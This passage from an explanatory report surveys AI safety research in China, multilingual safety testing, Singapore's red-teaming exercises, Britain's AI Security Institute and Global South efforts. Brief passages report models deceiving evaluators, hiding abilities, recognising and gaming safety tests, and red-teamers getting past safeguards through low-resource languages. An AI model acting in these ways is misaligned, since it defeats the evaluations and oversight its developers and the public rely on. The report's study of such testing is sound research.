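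Chinese official bodies now pay more attention to the risks that Western labs emphasise. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China described a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of advanced AI. The think tank ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. In September 2026, TC260 published a new version of its national safety framework, which covers models that take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive the people evaluating them, or hide their abilities. TC260 has also produced a 90-page report on the safety of autonomous agents.

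Researchers at Chinese companies also follow American work directly. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes visits to labs in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, where a researcher who trained AI agents said the team took some of its cues on safety from Western organisations such as METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes a similar convergence in companies' public commitments. Both accounts describe American ideas spreading to China. Showing that Chinese groups had changed the direction of the whole field would require examples of American developers adopting Chinese tests.

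### Tests that reflect Chinese priorities

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry, tests models on a platform called Fangsheng. The platform covers gender bias and violent content, as many Western tests do, but also "public order and morality", according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. A model might do well on that last criterion by refusing to discuss politics, so developers in other countries have little reason to adopt it. The criterion adds variety to the world's safety tests but may not improve safety.

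CAICT's coverage of more dangerous behaviour has been uneven. Its first AI safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about whether a model showed a desire for power or hostility to humanity. At the end of that year, CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models (which also handle images or other media) against attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. The newsletter ChinAI (2025) praised CAICT for updating its results every quarter, when another Chinese benchmark had gone about 18 months without an update, but noted that the scope had shrunk. Version 2.0 widened the scope again to include frontier risks (AI Safety in China, 2026).

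CAICT does not publicly link scores to companies, so outsiders cannot check a particular result, and a developer with a poor score faces little public pressure to improve. This makes the benchmark less useful for safety research than a smaller test with named models and published questions would be.

A more promising difference concerns people's attachment to chatbots. TC260's priorities for 2026 include the safety of services that imitate human interaction. A new regulation bans companies from offering virtual partners or family members to minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Chinese companies now have a legal reason to study relationships with chatbots, a subject on which Strauss and colleagues found no papers, but the rules are not evidence that anyone has found a good way to measure emotional dependence.

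### Published safety results

Research papers give little evidence of whether companies test the models they sell. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked for published safety results on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reported that the firm found results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine of the 31 had results at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 fall in neither group, perhaps because their developers made claims too general to count.

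SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. It counted a disclosure only if it gave a number or a substantive finding about a particular model, on a subject such as harmful answers, privacy, dangerous abilities, refusals, or resistance to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). It did not count a statement that the company had trained or tested the model for safety. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report on the review, the 857 releases consisted of 741 product models and 116 research models, and a result for one model did not count for its other sizes or versions.

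This last rule has a large effect on the percentage. A company that releases a model in ten sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest has disclosed results for one release in ten, even if the other nine are much weaker and pose fewer risks. Companies also name and divide their releases differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank the companies. The nine companies averaged 95 releases each, far more than the number of frontier models any of them has built. The review also goes back to 2021, when hardly anyone used chatbots, so a low average over the whole period could hide an improvement in the last year.

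SemiAnalysis did not publish a comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have issued system cards or safety reports for some of their major models, but they have also released smaller models and research versions. Their percentages would probably be higher, but this review does not show by how much. It also does not show how much testing Chinese companies do in private. DeepSeek, for example, says that it evaluates its models for safety and attacks them to find weaknesses, but such a general description would not count.

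SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had launched a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This finding is more informative than the previous one because it does not depend on the number of minor releases. Outside researchers who wanted to know how a leading Chinese model performed in all three areas had to test it themselves.

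Several companies changed their practices soon afterwards. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese developer. DeepSeek hired an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control, and Z.ai conducted security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. The column is an opinion piece, and the length of Tencent's system card is not evidence that the tests were good. But outside evaluations are the kind of evidence that SemiAnalysis had found missing.

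Tencent also tried to make Hy4 safer by removing training material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). It limited the cybersecurity data to defensive content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Filtering suits an open-weight developer, which cannot monitor how people use their copies or recall a dangerous model, while a closed developer can leave the knowledge in and block suspicious requests. But filtering makes the model less useful to security staff, who use the same techniques to test their own systems, and a determined attacker may be able to retrain the model on the missing material.

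Such methods come closest to a new research problem that Chinese developers have reason to pursue. A company that regularly releases the weights of its best models needs safeguards that still work after other people modify those models. An American open-weight developer would face the same problem.

### Grades for Chinese companies

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers from A+ to F on six aspects of safety, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

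| Developer | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | C− |
| Meta | D+ | D− | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F |
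| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies also failed on plans for existential safety, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral. The overall grades of Z.ai and DeepSeek fell from a D in the previous edition.

These grades may favour Western forms of self-governance. Several indicators concern public whistleblowing policies, voluntary safety commitments, and reports to a scheme run by the G7, of which China is not a member. A Chinese company may focus on meeting government requirements and see little reason to publish its own safety framework. The institute tried to reduce this bias by giving the experts an account of Chinese law and standards, and one of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. It also surveyed the companies for evidence, and Z.ai responded but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not.

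The grades partly support the objection. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got their best grades on current harms, where much of the evidence comes from standard tests that anyone can run. They scored above Meta there and only slightly below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They did far worse on governance and risk assessment, where the experts relied more on what companies disclose. The index may therefore exaggerate how much less safe their products are.

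Regulation does not fully answer the criticism. SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, but do not require developers to assess or report risks from a model's capabilities. According to ChinAI, the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan said in an interview that frontier regulation does not require regular attempts to break a model's safeguards, and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and on prompt reporting to the government. A company that relies on Chinese law may therefore have good safeguards against offensive answers but no tests of whether its models can help with biological weapons. The failing grades for risk assessment concern this kind of testing.

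xAI and Mistral both scored below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, even though they work in places where public safety frameworks are common, which also counts against a simple Western bias. According to the institute, the two Chinese companies' grades largely reflect Chinese regulation, since neither has published a full framework. The experts therefore seem to have given them some credit for the rules they work under. The experts would still miss a private test that a company never mentions, as would SemiAnalysis's review, so the two sources partly repeat the same evidence.

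### Funding

Chinese safety research has no equivalent of Coefficient Giving. In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino argues that the field is limited more by a lack of money than by a lack of concern about AI. He writes that independent groups have "basically no money". In Beijing he met talented people who wanted to work on safety full time but found few paid positions outside underfunded doctoral programmes.

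China has enough rich people to change this. Corvino cites Forbes's count of 539 billionaires with a combined $2.2 trillion. But Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 per cent of the Chinese total, whereas individuals gave 67 per cent of the American total. Most Chinese donations go to established causes such as health and education.

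Charity law helps to explain the pattern. The 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and a 2023 amendment added that charitable work must uphold the Communist Party's leadership. Donors can support education with little political risk, but funding an independent group that criticises national AI policy is riskier.

China restricts foreign funding more tightly, so an American foundation cannot create a Chinese safety field through grants alone. Under the Overseas NGO Law, a foreign non-profit must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and it must send money for a temporary project through the partner's bank account. Corvino cites the researcher Shawn Shieh, who found that many Chinese non-profits got 80 to 90 per cent of their funding from foreign sources before the law, and the same share from Chinese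 sources in the years after it.

Universities and the state do most of the safety work instead. Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have staff and official support, but safety is only part of their job. Shanghai AI Laboratory also develops the InternLM models, and the Beijing Academy trains its own models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025 as a network. Corvino points out that its people already worked at other institutions.

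He thinks this arrangement discourages unusual research. When he became interested in AI safety in 2019, many ideas that are now familiar still sounded like science fiction, and small Western non-profits could pursue them before governments took an interest. State institutions are more hierarchical and must consider official priorities, while commercial safety firms need paying customers.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. EconoTimes notes that the available figures do not show how much independent safety groups receive. Donations to Chinese scientific research totaled 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) in 2023, but nobody knows how much of that went to AI safety. The growth in papers also shows that a field can expand with little philanthropy. If Corvino is right, the loss would mainly be strange ideas that nobody pursued, which cannot be measured by counting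 papers.

Safety researchers in China and the West depend on very different funders, yet they work on many of the same frontier risks. Chinese groups may take their questions from the Western literature, which fits what visitors heard in Chinese labs. The overlap is probably also partly because anyone who studies advanced models closely can see these risks. If borrowing is the main reason, adding another source of money would not by itself produce new questions.

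A shortage of chips may narrow the work further. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes a general lack of computing power and the extra engineering that Chinese developers need to adapt their models to domestic chips. Extensive safety tests need the same machines as training and serving paying customers, so even a well-intentioned developer may cut back on testing.

### Open-weight models as research material

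Chinese developers' open-weight models also support safety research that the developers neither fund nor carry out. Anyone can download one of these models, retrain it to show a particular fault, and keep an unchanged copy so that others can repeat the experiment. Researchers don't need the developer's permission for each experiment, or a large budget if the model is small.

Chinese models have become a common choice for fine-tuning. In September 2025, 63 per cent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, used a Chinese base model, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* as reported by The Decoder. Alibaba's Qwen became the site's most downloaded family of language models that month, overtaking Meta's Llama. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads and American developers for 15.8 per cent.

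These figures are only a proxy for use in safety research, because hobbyists and companies produce many of the modified models and some downloads come from automated systems. A direct measure would record which models each safety paper used and whether its experiments required access to the weights.

When Betley and colleagues repeated their insecure-code experiment on other models, an open-weight Qwen model showed one of the strongest effects. Other groups can download that model and investigate what changed inside it, which they cannot do with GPT-4o. A Shanghai safety lab with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models for abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, and Thorbecke reports that the lab found early versions of those abilities. A lab in Singapore found that Chinese models had begun to recognise when they were being tested, according to the South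 China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

Without Chinese developers, researchers would still have had open models from Meta, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI, but many would have worked with weaker models. At the time of the Stanford analysis, 22 releases from five Chinese labs placed above the best open American model on one popular chatbot ranking. The stronger Chinese models help most with research on risks that appear only in capable systems. For a basic study of how a small network stores facts, an American or French model might have worked equally well.

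Reliance on these models creates a new kind of concentration. If hundreds of safety papers use Qwen, a peculiarity of Alibaba's training data could affect all their results, and researchers might mistake its effects for a general property of language models. Repeating an important experiment on models from several developers would reduce this risk, but it takes more time and computing power.

The supply of new open-weight models is also uncertain. Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed, and China introduced AI export controls in 2026, although Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China* that it expected open-weight releases to continue. Researchers can keep using the copies they have, but they will learn less and less from them about the newest systems.

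## What researchers outside the United States and China have added

Most countries have no frontier developer, so their researchers contribute to AI safety mainly by testing models built elsewhere, adapting open-weight models and funding research. Teams in Singapore, Canada, Kenya and several other countries have found failures that English-language tests miss, but there is little evidence so far that frontier developers changed their models in response. Britain's AI Security Institute has had a clearer effect, since it tests some models before their release and reports the faults to the companies.

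### Languages other than English

One of the most careful counts of the languages studied in safety research is a review by Yong and colleagues. Three of the five researchers work at the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian developer. The team searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety", discarded the 28 per cent of papers that had nothing to do with the safety of language models, and recorded which languages the rest studied.

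| Year | English only | Other languages, or several | English only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86 |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73 |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85 |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76 |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77 |

Yong and colleagues conclude that the gap is growing. The lead of English-only papers did increase, from 5 in 2020 to 83 in 2024, because the field grew enormously. But their share of the papers barely changed, from 78 per cent in 2020 to 2023 to 77 per cent in 2024.

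The true imbalance could be larger, because the reviewers chose these conferences expecting more linguistic variety there than at the big machine learning conferences, where English may dominate even more. It could also be smaller, because a study of hate speech in Amharic, for example, would be missing from the count if its abstract never used the word "safety".

English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. The only paper on Afrikaans covered about 30 languages, so it had little room to examine what is specific to Afrikaans speakers. All the papers named the languages they studied except about half of the English-only ones, which were written as if their results would hold for any language.

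Test data show a similar imbalance. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets, or 78 per cent, were entirely in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) excluded English-only studies, but English still dominated the benchmarks, training methods and attacks in the remaining studies. Studies of several languages normally include English for comparison, which makes this result less surprising.

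Many tests in other languages were translated from English. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, lists this reliance on translation as a recurring feature. A translated test can show whether a model recognises an English speaker's idea of a dangerous request in Thai, but not whether it recognises an insult that exists only in Thai. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which some people in South-East Asia use to disparage people of Asian descent who have supposedly become too Western. An English-speaking test designer would have little reason to include it.

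A good average can also hide a serious failure in one language. Yong and colleagues reexamined another team's harmlessness scores for early chatbots in ten languages. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (86 to 82) but a lower worst score (63 to 70). The open-weight model Vicuna averaged 69 but scored 18 in Bengali. These models are long out of date, but a developer that reports only the average could still release a new model with the same kind of fault.

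Few developers had published evidence of testing their models' safety in several languages. Among the top models on a popular chatbot ranking, 24 had a system report, and 20 of those supported a wide range of languages. Only five of the reports described both safety training and *red-teaming* (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in several languages. Yong and colleagues cite Meta, OpenAI and Cohere as companies that had made an effort. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them, and the companies that did publish may have been responding to customer complaints rather than outside research.

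*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Cohere, explained the language gap to policymakers as well as to other researchers. Cohere sells multilingual models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. That may be why it studies a problem that larger competitors neglect, but it is also a reason to want independent confirmation.

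### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have provided some of that confirmation. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's institute, with bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The partners tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

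The full test had 699 questions in each language, but some languages received only part of it. The questions covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. People and machines translated more than 6,000 questions from English, and native speakers checked the translations. A third AI model judged the answers, then people from the institutes judged them too. Where the two disagreed, the human judgment was used.

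On average, people found 15 per cent of one model's answers unacceptable and 26 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. The difference between the two models was therefore about as large as the difference between languages. In Kiswahili, the models' results were up to 31 percentage points apart, so a Kenyan's protection depended heavily on which developer built the chatbot.

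Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, especially outside English. At least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. There is plenty of Japanese and Korean text online, so a shortage of text cannot be the whole explanation. The test itself may be part of the problem. Commercial products usually keep the developer's instructions separate from what the user types, but the testers put both into one message, which gave the model less indication of which instructions took priority.

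Models were sometimes safer in other languages than in English. On privacy, the acceptability rate in English was about 8 per cent below that of the best other language for one model and about 14 per cent below for the other. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that a model was as likely to fail only in English as only in Cantonese.

Some of the failures outside English may have been due to poor fluency, because an acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, and models produced more nonsense in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. One Telugu answer about a person's parentage moved on to invented film history and then switched to English. Such an answer is useless, and could be dangerous in a medical setting, but giving it is a different fault from helping a criminal. The partners added a "not applicable" label for some odd cases and recommended more detailed labels for future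 tests.

The comparison between human and machine judges is probably more useful to developers than the scores. Companies often use one model to grade another because it is cheap. In this test the automated judge disagreed with people on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of Telugu answers and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin answers. The most common reason was that the judge accepted harmful answers because they began with a warning. A developer with no Japanese-speaking reviewers could make the same mistake on every model it tests.

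Local reviewers also noticed problems with the questions. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One supposedly illegal request concerned a T.S. Eliot poem, but the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so it would not have been wrong for a model to help. The right answer to a question may differ between countries, which limits how well a single score can rank languages.

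Vij and colleagues call their results indicative. Most came from one run per language, and few people checked the results in each language. They advise developers to train and test models on material written in other languages instead of relying on safety in English to carry over. But they published the scores without saying which model was which, so neither Google nor Mistral faced public pressure to improve. The anonymity also makes it hard to tell whether the exercise led to any improvement. The test questions are public, so developers can use them to test newer models.

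The group of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), has also run a joint exercise on the safety of AI agents. Several researchers who worked on the language tests took part, including some from Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. A standing group can improve its methods from one test to the next.

### Singapore's red-teaming exercises

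The institutes started from English questions, whereas Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked people in each country what kinds of bias mattered there. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in subjects such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models in November 2024. These were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, from the national programme AI Singapore.

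Each country's specialists first listed the prejudices that concerned them most. Vietnam's ranked stereotypes about northerners and southerners first, India's added caste, and South Korea's added physical appearance. The participants then behaved like ordinary users rather than attackers, first in English and then in a regional language, and reported any answer they considered biased. In 86 per cent of the successful cases, a single message was enough to elicit bias. In one story about Singaporean prisoners, a model gave each man a name that signalled an ethnicity stereotypically linked to his offence.

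| Type of bias | Reported answers confirmed as biased, English (%) | Regional languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2 | 69.6 |
| Geography or nationality | 48.9 | 64.8 |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| Social class | 46.2 | 66.2 |
| Country-specific | 44.3 | 77.3 |
| All | 49.2 | 67.2 |

The percentages are the share of submitted answers that reviewers confirmed as biased, not the share of all answers that were biased. Participants submitted only answers they already considered biased, and nobody counted the harmless ones they saw. If a model gave one biased answer in a hundred, and participants submitted only that one, the score would be 100 per cent once a reviewer confirmed it.

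The comparison between languages also has a serious weakness, because staff connected with IMDA reviewed the English answers while each country appointed its own reviewer for the regional language. A Thai reviewer may recognise an insult that a reviewer in Singapore would miss, or may be stricter. The regional-language answers could then look worse even if the models were equally biased in both languages. IMDA acknowledges that the participants' language skills and other factors affected the result. In a better test, the same bilingual reviewers would judge both sets of answers without knowing which model produced them.

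The list of local prejudices does not depend on the percentages, and it may be the exercise's best contribution. It gives test designers material they would not get by translating an American benchmark. IMDA planned to turn the data into tests. The four developers had agreed to take part, so they could easily get the results, but IMDA's report does not describe any change to their models that resulted from the exercise.

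The second exercise tested whether applications reveal information they should keep private. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract secrets from simulated applications. In the most striking case, a participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. This is one person's experience with one application, and what they learned in one language might have helped in the other. IMDA plans to publish a full report later in 2026. If the larger dataset shows the same pattern, it would matter to any bank that offers a chatbot in several languages, because an attacker can choose the language in which the chatbot is easiest to exploit.

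### Regional developers and what they borrow

A regional lab can work on models without paying for frontier training, as AI Singapore did with SEA-LION. For the version used in Singapore's first exercise, "gemma2-9b-sea-lionv3-base", AI Singapore adapted one of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models to South-East Asian languages. Google had paid for the most expensive stage of training, so AI Singapore could concentrate on what the original model lacked.

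A "base" model has usually not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. If that was true of SEA-LION, comparing it with finished products such as Claude was unfair, and the exercise provides little evidence about AI Singapore's own safety training.

*Safe at the Margins* (2025) studies safety training for Singlish, the variety of English spoken in Singapore, as a case study for other varieties with few written resources. A model that performs very well in standard English may still misinterpret a threat or an insult in Singlish. Most statistics count Singlish as English, so a survey that sorts papers only by language would overlook this kind of work.

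Developers that build on another company's model are less independent. A model built on Gemma may inherit faults from Google's training data, so SEA-LION and Gemma may fail on the same questions. Google also decides whether to release the next version and under what licence. AI Singapore adds knowledge of the region and a separate team, but counting it as a separate developer greatly overstates the diversity of models. Cohere comes closer to being an independent source because it develops its own models, though it operates on a smaller scale than the largest American companies.

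### Britain's AI Security Institute

Regional labs usually study a model after its public release, but Britain's institute sometimes tests one beforehand. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, though no British law requires them to. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

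In return, the institute offers the companies specialists in biology and cybersecurity. It can also work with the intelligence services, and it has no competing product. A company may well prefer to learn about a weakness from the institute than from the press.

This arrangement has produced the best evidence that outsiders changed a frontier developer's safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described weaknesses that the British and American institutes had found. Anthropic wrote that one attack led it to redesign part of its safeguards instead of only fixing that fault. OpenAI reported that it had made changes after the British institute tested its protections against biological misuse. Both accounts come from the companies, which decide what to disclose, and the American institute shares the credit. Even so, they link outside findings to changes in safeguards, whereas nobody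 has traced a correction in a particular model to a particular finding from the language tests.

Voluntary access is also the institute's main weakness. A company can give the institute less time, a restricted version of the model or no access at all, and the institute cannot force the company to delay a launch. An institute that fears losing access may hesitate to publish embarrassing results. Britain avoids the cost of building a frontier model, but its influence depends on the companies it is supposed to examine.

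The institute also influences what other researchers study through the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025 with about £15 million for research on alignment and control. The fund offered grants of up to £1 million, along with credits for Amazon's cloud computing. These credits let academics run experiments on open-weight models that need more than four GPUs, but they would not pay for training a frontier model.

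The fund brings in new money that is not entirely independent. Its original partners included Anthropic and Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with chips, as well as Canada's AI safety institute and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The initial £15 million was only about a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. It isn't possible to tell from a list of the fund's grants whether it has changed the direction of research.

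### Dangers inside models and harms in use

Both the British and the regional tests mostly put questions to a model and judge the answers. Liz Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa thinks this approach misses much of the harm AI does in Africa. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which arise from how institutions use a system and the society in which they use it.

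Her examples include a credit-scoring system that keeps informal workers from borrowing and an automated welfare system that offers no appeal. A model used in such systems could pass every frontier safety test and still do serious damage. She also cites an international scientific panel that found machines translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A doctor who speaks the language would probably notice the error, but a patient relying only on a phone might not.

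Orembo's second point is that safety rules depend on institutions that their writers take for granted. A company's transparency report can protect people if journalists read it, a regulator can investigate and a court can order compensation. Where those institutions are weak, the same report may change nothing. A model's safety therefore depends partly on the country that imports it, and the developer cannot measure that safety in its own country.

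The joint language tests partly weaken her case, because they show that the institutes study more than weapons and loss of control. With Kenyan help, the institutes tested privacy and ordinary crime in Kiswahili. But the tests also support her case, because the testers examined isolated answers and did not follow anyone who had lost a loan or tried to challenge a benefits decision. Strauss and colleagues found that American companies and universities also publish little about systems in use.

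Specialists in frontier risks reasonably reply that if a model helped somebody create a dangerous virus, the disease could reach Nairobi even if nobody there had used the model, and better Kenyan courts would not stop it. Few people have the expertise to test for such dangers, and some of the work needs secrecy and access to unreleased models, so it makes sense for a small number of well-equipped teams to do it for everybody. Because the harm could be so large, there would be a case for this work even if the probability were low.

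Orembo accepts that these dangers deserve serious attention, so the disagreement is mainly about priorities. The two kinds of work require different skills, which limits the conflict. A virologist who tests models in London could not easily take over a study of welfare claims in Kenya. But the two still compete for money and places at international meetings, and over what "safety" means. Some of her examples could also occur without a frontier model. A simple statistical formula can exclude informal workers from credit, and banking law may be a better remedy than a new AI benchmark.

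She proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, since most of the continent's 54 countries could not afford one each. It would test imported systems and contribute African languages to international benchmarks. Kenya already belongs to the network of safety institutes, but she argues it still needs more technical capacity to test frontier systems on its own. A regional institute would also have to persuade companies to grant it access, and it would have less to offer in exchange than Britain has.

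### The Global South network

Researchers have begun to organise the kind of work Orembo wants without waiting for a new institute. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. The Global Center on AI Governance, one of its founders, lists the other founders as Digital Futures Lab, ITS Rio, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, and International Innovation Corps.

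At the launch, which Digital Watch covered, the network promised five projects for its first year:

- multilingual benchmarks
- a classification of gender-related harms
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on work
- an assessment of AI tools for health workers

The guidance for buyers may be the most practical of these. A government in the Global South can rarely influence how a company trains its models, but it can refuse to buy a model that fails a test in its citizens' languages. At the launch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained that nobody is penalized for being unsafe, and losing a public contract would be such a penalty.

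Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said health tools need local testing because they can misread local phrases. In some languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates as "thrown away water", and a system that takes it literally could miss an emergency. Fixing such errors one language at a time is slow. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Masakhane, a group that works on African languages, covers 50 of them. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could extend careful local evaluation to thousands of languages and keep paying for it.

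By May 2026 the network had announced more work than it had finished. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), a newsletter, introduces a Global South AI Safety Report that will cover how people use AI, what harms result and where existing safety frameworks fall short. The network hopes to publish the first edition before the next AI summit, in Switzerland in 2027. It had also sent a submission to the United Nations dialogue on AI governance that called for tests suited to local conditions and evaluators independent of industry. Three months is a short time to build a benchmark, so the lack of results is little indication of how good the work will be.

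That week, Abhishek Singh, who leads India's national AI programme, said that the companies behind the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments had agreed to share usage data and develop multilingual performance benchmarks. Usage data could help with the problem Orembo describes because it shows what people do with a system rather than how it answers a test. But the commitments are voluntary, and Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* warns that they could turn into a box-checking exercise. The companies also made them at the summit where the network was launched, so the network cannot have caused them. A better sign of the network's influence would be a developer delaying the release of a model, or retraining it, after it failed one of the network's tests.

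Money for this work still comes largely from richer countries. The Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety Peace and Security* describes a research centre led by the University of Cape Town, with funding from the British and Canadian governments. The centre gives African researchers jobs and training and lets them study local problems, but a change of policy in London or Ottawa could end it. At the network's launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras raised another danger, that several similar networks starting at once might compete instead of coordinating.

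### Whether countries choose new topics

In all these projects, people chose problems close to their own experience. A much larger study suggests that countries usually develop AI research this way. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and examined which topics each country took up.

Zhou and colleagues measured a country's specialisation in a topic by dividing the topic's share of the country's AI papers by its share of the world's. If robotics made up 6 per cent of Japan's papers and 3 per cent of the world's, Japan's score would be 2, and any score above 1 counts as a specialisation. They also measured how close two topics are by how much their authors overlap. If many people who write about speech recognition also write about translation, a country that is good at one should find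 it easier to move into the other.

From one decade to the next, a country was more likely to gain a specialisation in a topic if it already specialised in related ones. Papers with a high score for closeness to their country's existing strengths (about 0.6) were also roughly four times as likely to be among the most cited 5 per cent as papers with a low score (about 0.1). Researchers who move far from their country's specialities therefore seem less likely to produce highly cited work, although the best researchers may choose to work where their country is already strong.

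New entrants tend to choose topics that are familiar to them, which may be unfamiliar to the field. Japan specialised in robotics, France in mathematical topics and Germany in language processing. If each moved into safety from its existing strength, Japanese researchers might study accidents with robots while French researchers worked on formal guarantees. The world's research would become more varied even though each country had stayed close to its own specialty.

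The study does not treat safety as a separate topic, and its data end before ChatGPT. It also compares countries rather than labs, so one group's work could differ greatly from that of others in its country. Still, it gives funders a reason to look at what a country's researchers already do well before paying for a new safety centre there. A grant to a strong language-processing group in Nairobi is more likely to produce good work on Kiswahili than on the inner workings of frontier models, unless the funder also pays for the people and computing power that research on frontier models requires.

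## What studies of other sciences show

Zhou and colleagues found that countries take up topics close to what they already do, but they could not observe how a field would have developed without its newcomers. Nobody has made that comparison for AI safety. Economists have come closer in other fields. In mouse genetics, cheaper access to research tools brought in new researchers and probably new topics. In medicine, patents by women addressed women's health more often than patents by men. In farming, research concentrated in rich countries was poorly suited to farmers elsewhere. These results apply best to safety research that outsiders can do on finished models, and much less to work that depends on a frontier developer's unreleased systems.

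### Cheaper access to laboratory mice

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied a sudden change in access to genetically engineered mice, which are used to study cancer and other diseases. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two kinds. Oncomice carry an added gene that makes them prone to disease, while Cre-lox mice have a gene that scientists can turn off in a particular tissue. A university that wanted a licence had to report its progress to DuPont every year, limit informal sharing of mice, and promise DuPont a share of revenue from any resulting product. Very few universities signed. Developing an engineered mouse from scratch took at least 18 months.

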